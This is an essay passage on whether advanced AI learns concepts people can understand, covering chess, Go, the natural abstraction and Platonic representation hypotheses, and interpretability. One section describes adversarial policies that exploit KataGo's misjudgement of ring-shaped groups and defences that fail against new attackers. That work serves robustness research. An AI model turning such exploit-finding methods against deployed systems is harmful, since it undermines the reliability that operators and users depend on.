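Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, treats making programs intelligible to the user as a goal of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful and cheaper to obtain.

At one extreme is a table that lists a move for each position. A person could play from a printed copy by looking up each position, but wouldn't learn why the moves work. At the other extreme is a short program that contains just the rules and searches to the end of the game. Anyone can understand and check it, but nobody can carry it out in their head. Michie used the term "human window" for the region between these extremes, where a person can both understand a method and use it.

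Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program that could fit in the window. One starts from the table and groups positions that call for the same move, using features that a person can recognise. The other starts from the search and divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so the program only has to search as far as the next goal. Either method uses far less memory than the full table and far less calculation than the full search.

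They also argue that such programs would be the most efficient to run, given a suitable choice of computers. A program that relies almost entirely on calculation can avoid much of it by using a little more memory, and the reverse is true of a program that relies almost entirely on memory, so the most efficient program uses some of both. This is a reason to expect something like concepts in any player with limited resources. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, so AlphaZero's network has to compress what it learns.

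The argument does not show that the most efficient program would fall within the human window. Michie himself said the best compromise between calculation and memory depends on how difficult each is relative to the other. A person can keep only a few moves in mind, while a computer can search thousands of positions and store millions of exceptions. The computer's most efficient method might divide the ending into 5,000 stages, each with a sensible goal, which is more than any master could remember.

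Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s, the steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to take over if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of the computer's actions, so they intervened when it was working properly. After learning to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when something did go wrong. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned that computer systems outside the human window would become impossible to control.

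### Rings of stones in Go

In other cases the human concept is clearly better. In Go, a large group of stones sometimes forms a ring. An amateur judges the ring's safety the same way as any other group's, by its eyes, its liberties and the enemy stones nearby. Strong programs can treat such a ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it, and lose a game they were winning.

Search doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that an opponent trained to exploit the misjudgement could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions before each move. A Go expert on the research team then learned the strategy and beat several leading programs without a computer's help, so the weakness doesn't depend on moves that only another machine could find.

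Self-play may help explain why such a large mistake persists. Both sides use the same network, so if it evaluates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack one. The mistake then rarely loses a game, so training does little to correct it. People play against opponents with different weaknesses, and their teachers can tell them that a group's shape doesn't matter.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by training the program against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more systematically. The first trained the program on positions people had constructed to show the weakness. The second alternated between training the program against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved program. The third changed the network's architecture.

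Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably exploited variants of the same misjudgement. The failure of the third defence suggests that the original architecture wasn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues say that defences need to generalise better from their examples and that training needs to be more varied.

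The defended programs apparently had to relearn that a ring can die for every new ring, much as ELF OpenGo seems to have memorised particular ladders. A person who understands why a ring can die can apply that understanding to new ones. This is good evidence that the programs' concept of a safe group differs from an amateur's, even though the two agree in nearly every ordinary game.

However, the comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because an attacker can play a fixed network as many times as needed to find a weakness, and nobody can do this to a human professional. Professionals may also have serious blind spots. Their rapid improvement after 2016 suggests that they had shared some misjudgements for decades.

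A probe for "this group is safe" could easily miss the difference. If trained on ordinary games, it might score almost perfectly on KataGo, because rings in danger are so rare in them.

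## Should advanced AI be expected to have concepts people can understand?

McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero partly to find out whether people can hope to understand advanced AI systems. Researchers had already found recognisable concepts in other neural networks, such as a unit in an image classifier that responds to mountain tops. But those networks had learned from data that people produced, and none outperformed people. AlphaZero learned without human games and plays better than any human. McGrath and colleagues reasoned that if human concepts turned up even in AlphaZero, they would probably turn up in other systems.

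This argument makes several assumptions, which are easier to examine separately:

1. AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that human experts use.
2. It did not get them from people.
3. It learned them because its environment rewards them, so other capable learners in that environment would learn them too.
4. The wider world rewards human concepts in a similar way.
5. Therefore, advanced AI systems will have concepts that people can understand.

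The probes support premise 1, although they can't show how many other concepts the network has. Premise 2 is true of the training data, but people designed the game. Players changed the rules of chess over centuries and presumably kept the versions they could follow and enjoy. If someone generated rules at random, the best strategy might be impossible to put into words, and nobody would play the game long enough to become an expert. So the games we can study may suit human concepts unusually well.

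Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4.

### Information that matters far away

Some AI safety researchers took the AlphaZero results as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which, if true, would support both premises. John Wentworth sets out the hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starting from the observation that very little of the information about one part of the world matters to distant parts. For example, a gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

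The hypothesis claims that small summaries like this are enough to predict things far away, that people's everyday concepts (trees, cars, other people) are such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will settle on roughly the same ones. Wentworth thinks that if all three claims are true, AI safety becomes much simpler, because people could describe what they want in terms the system already has.

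His post *The Telephone Theorem* gives a mathematical reason to expect small summaries. In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after *n* whispers. The mutual information *I*(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much the later version reveals about the original, and it can never rise:

*I*(M₀; M₁) ≥ *I*(M₀; M₂) ≥ *I*(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must approach some limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so the only information that survives over a long distance is what nearly every step passes on almost perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, collisions scramble the positions of the molecules, but the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. That is why physicists can describe a gas by a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

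A commenter on the post pointed out that the theorem keeps the target of the prediction fixed and moves the observer further away, so it doesn't show that one small summary of a nearby object is enough to predict many different distant things.

### How long does a lead in material last?

A chess game is a bit like a game of Telephone, because each position depends on the one before it and on the players' choices. Every move changes where some piece stands, so most details of a position soon go out of date. Material lasts much longer. A game can have at most 30 captures, so in a game of 80 turns, at least 50 don't change the material, except for the occasional promotion. Many captures also come in pairs, such as a knight for a knight, which restore the earlier difference in material between the players.

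The same reasoning partly explains king safety. Pawns can't move backwards, so damage to the king's shelter is often permanent. This fits Kramnik's observation that permanent weaknesses disappear in Pawn-sideways chess.

But a feature can last without having much effect on the result. Whose turn it is now determines whose turn it will be 40 moves later, yet it is little help in predicting who will win. A learner has to find out which lasting features affect the result, and by how much. Anyone can also work out from the rules that material lasts, so AlphaZero's concept of material fits the natural abstraction hypothesis and the rules explanation equally well.

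### When does a concept translate?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be certain that its concept translates into another learner's terms. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them also has a hidden variable that explains how the observations are related. Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if her variable Λ meets two conditions:

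Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two distant parts of the gas. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one part doesn't help you predict those in the other.

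Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as his hidden variable, without summarising either. Alice can be certain of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each contain her concept.

Material doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Two positions ten moves apart in the same game often have the same difference in material, so redundancy roughly holds. But mediation fails, because the positions also share much of their pawn structure, which the difference in material doesn't account for. AlphaZero's concept of material may still translate into an expert's, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

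The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a bigger problem for advanced AI, because a system that outperforms people will predict some things better than they do. The theorem could still apply to the observations that people and the system predict alike, since Wentworth and Lorell allow the two learners to disagree about others, but it guarantees nothing about the knowledge that makes the system superhuman.

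Wentworth and Lorell also say that variables meeting both conditions don't always exist. They instead use observations to argue that learners converge in practice. For example, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, criticises its progress and its relevance to making AI safe.

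### Is chess too easy?

One could still object that we can learn little from chess about other domains. The rules of chess nearly force any learner to notice material, and most domains have no written rules. Human experts and AlphaZero also developed their concepts on the same board, with everything on it visible and the same goal of winning. It isn't surprising that they share some concepts, and the agreement may not hold when people and machines have less in common.

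This objection is strongest for material. It is weaker for concepts such as king safety or the corner sequences in Go, because nobody knows a short calculation that produces their value. A defender of the argument could also reply that the world has laws, even though nobody wrote them down. Conservation of energy plays the same part in a gas as the rule about captures does in chess. But concepts such as a tree or a promise are much further removed from the laws of physics than a lead in material is from the rules of chess.

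A game's fixed goal may matter just as much. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be useful for almost any goal, because they contain the information relevant in many places. Antichess, where players try to lose their pieces, is a small test of this. In Pav's data, material mattered far less in Antichess than in ordinary chess, so an Antichess expert would have much less use for the concept.

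### Do other AI systems share representations?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that as neural networks improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are like the shadows because both come from the same underlying world.

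Huh and colleagues compare two networks by finding the items that each network represents as most similar to a given item, its nearest neighbours. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The researchers also ran Wikipedia pictures through vision models and the captions through language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or about one shared neighbour in six. The researchers leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

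Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The first reason hardly applies to AlphaZero, which has only one task in each game. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and warn that special-purpose systems may learn shortcuts instead.

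AlphaZero had a single goal when it learned chess, which could count for or against expecting more advanced AI to have concepts people can understand. If a system with one goal still learned human concepts, a system with many goals might be under even more pressure to learn them. But AlphaZero may have learned them for reasons specific to chess, in which case its example is not evidence about systems with many tasks.

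Systems also converge less when they can observe different things. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a picture. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the language models matched the vision models better. This supports the claim in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview of that hypothesis, that convergence with human concepts probably depends heavily on how closely an AI system's data and knowledge match ours. Chess players and AlphaZero don't have this mismatch because both see the whole board.

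### How much of the similarity is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers could use to compare chess networks, give unrelated networks a score above zero. This false similarity grows with the number of activations relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so the best match improves by chance.

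To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items for one network, so that its picture of a dog might be paired with the other's caption about a bridge. They repeat this many times and count only the similarity above what shuffling usually produces. When the original score was the best match across layers, they also take the best match across layers in each shuffled comparison.

After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappears for CKA and other measures of overall similarity. The networks' representations still match significantly on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Any comparison of Leela with a differently trained chess network would need a similar correction. AlphaZero's layers have so many activations that a comparison using even a few thousand positions could show a lot of false similarity.

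The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare as well as in scale. It is therefore too early to conclude that networks agree only about neighbours.

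Even researchers who are confident about the similarity disagree about what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason to think they approach an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that networks learn a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. For AlphaZero, that would be a model of chess as AlphaZero plays it, which is much narrower than a model of reality.

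### Which models learned from people?

Similarity between AI systems supports the argument from chess only if the systems didn't all get their concepts from people, and most of the recent evidence can't rule that out.

| Comparison | What the models learned from | Could the models have got human concepts from people? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with one another | Text that people wrote | Yes |
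| Language models with vision models | Text, and photographs that people took | Yes |
| Vision models with one another | Photographs, some with human labels or captions | Partly, through the labels and the choice of subjects |
| AlphaZero with chess experts | Its own games | Only through the design of the game |

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models represented their input similarly, but the similarity didn't extend to the later processing that produces an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones (average CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612), so much of the similarity seems to come from the shared architecture.

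This doesn't necessarily mean training makes concepts less alike. An untrained network mostly preserves the similarities in its input, so two of them can score highly without having any concepts. The trained models may have developed the same concepts but scored lower because they store them differently. All the trained models had learned from human text, so even a perfect match would not show that they had found their concepts independently.

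Comparisons between language models and the brain have the same problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that larger and more broadly trained models should match brain recordings better. If they do, the reason could be that the models learned from text people wrote.

Colour is a better example. Huh and colleagues built a map of colours using only data on which colours tend to occur near each other in photographs. The map resembled the way people perceive similarities between colours, and so did a map built from language. The map from photographs used no text, although people had chosen what to photograph. However, colour similarity is a fairly simple concept, closer to material in chess than to king safety.

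Systems that choose actions would be the closest comparison to AlphaZero. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. For now, self-taught game players are among the best evidence on systems that learn independently, even though games are an artificial setting.

### Do concepts become stranger as systems improve?

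Even if current systems have recognisable concepts, stronger ones might not. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture about this by Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation.

According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger networks are harder because they lack the capacity to represent full concepts and rely on confused approximations. Networks become easier to understand again as they improve. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until networks reach about human level, after which their concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

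Chess gives some support for the rise, because many probe scores improved as AlphaZero trained. But Olah's explanation is about capacity, and AlphaZero's network stayed the same size throughout. The improvement shows that training makes human concepts easier to find, which would probably happen even if he is wrong about larger networks.

The evidence for a later fall is weaker. The low probe scores that Lomasov and colleagues found in deeper layers don't bear on it, because they all come from one network. Schut and colleagues found concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which fits Olah's prediction. But they looked only for such concepts, so their study can't show whether these make up a growing share of a system's concepts. In Go, ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional moves levelled off as the program got stronger, but matching moves are only indirect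 evidence about concepts.

AlphaZero's network may not be past the point where Olah expects interpretability to start falling. AlphaZero is superhuman when it uses search, but the probes examined the network alone. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, that network without search scored at least 300 rating points below a transformer that played at grandmaster level against people. The probes may therefore have found human concepts in a network of roughly expert strength, with search supplying the rest of AlphaZero's playing strength.

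A better test would use a series of networks with the same design but increasing size and strength, preferably including some that play well above grandmaster level without search. Researchers could measure the share of each network's value function that a fixed list of human concepts predicts. If Olah is right, this share should rise and then fall as the networks get stronger. A fall could also mean that the list was too short, so grandmasters would need to study the stronger networks' games and add any concepts they find missing.

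Outside games, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. These problems could equally reflect poor methods or an early fall in how well people can understand networks as they get stronger. Hubinger thinks the fall may partly be a limitation of human observers, and that people helped by AI systems might still understand stronger networks.

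### Some concepts, the important ones and the rest

Saying that advanced AI will have concepts people can understand could mean that it will have some human concepts, that it will have the important ones, or that people could learn its other concepts. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Advanced AI systems will very likely have some human concepts. AlphaZero and the Hex system learned some without training on human games, and systems trained on human text can learn them even more easily. But people might still not understand how these systems make decisions. For example, a chess system could count pawns exactly as a beginner does and still choose its moves for reasons that nobody understands.

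Whether a system will have the important concepts depends on what people need them for. In Go, the safety of a group is among the most important concepts, and the best programs misjudged it when the group formed a ring. In AI safety, the important concepts include the ones people use to say what they value. A commenter on Wentworth's original post doubted that these are natural abstractions. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice may also depend on human social instincts, which have a long and accidental evolutionary history.

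Wentworth replied that minds needn't use all the same abstractions, since a tribe on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. He claims only that natural abstractions are distinct from each other, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. If he is right, it would be easier to tell which concept a system is using, but a capable system could still have no concept of justice. In a set of slides, Wentworth likewise applies the hypothesis to most human concepts, not all. Board games can't show whether a capable system would have a concept of justice, because none of their concepts depend on what people owe each other.

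Another commenter distinguished useful abstractions from unique ones. Many different sets of concepts could help predict the same thing, just as competing scientific schools can each have some success. If so, finding a useful concept in a system wouldn't show that it is the human one. Researchers would have to check each concept that matters, and rings in Go show that checking ordinary cases isn't enough.

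The grandmasters' improvement after studying AlphaZero's moves is encouraging for the remaining concepts, although the study had no control group. The masters who failed to beat Thompson's rook endgame program show that good examples aren't always enough. People sometimes struggle even with each other's concepts. One commenter cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary.

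Wentworth points out that people can also refer to concepts too large to hold in mind. Nobody can recite the DNA sequence typical of a species of tree, but biologists can name it, study it and predict some of its effects. People might be able to do the same with an AI system's concepts. That would let researchers investigate a concept over months in a laboratory, but not judge a particular decision as it happens, because they would have to work out what the concept implies in that case.
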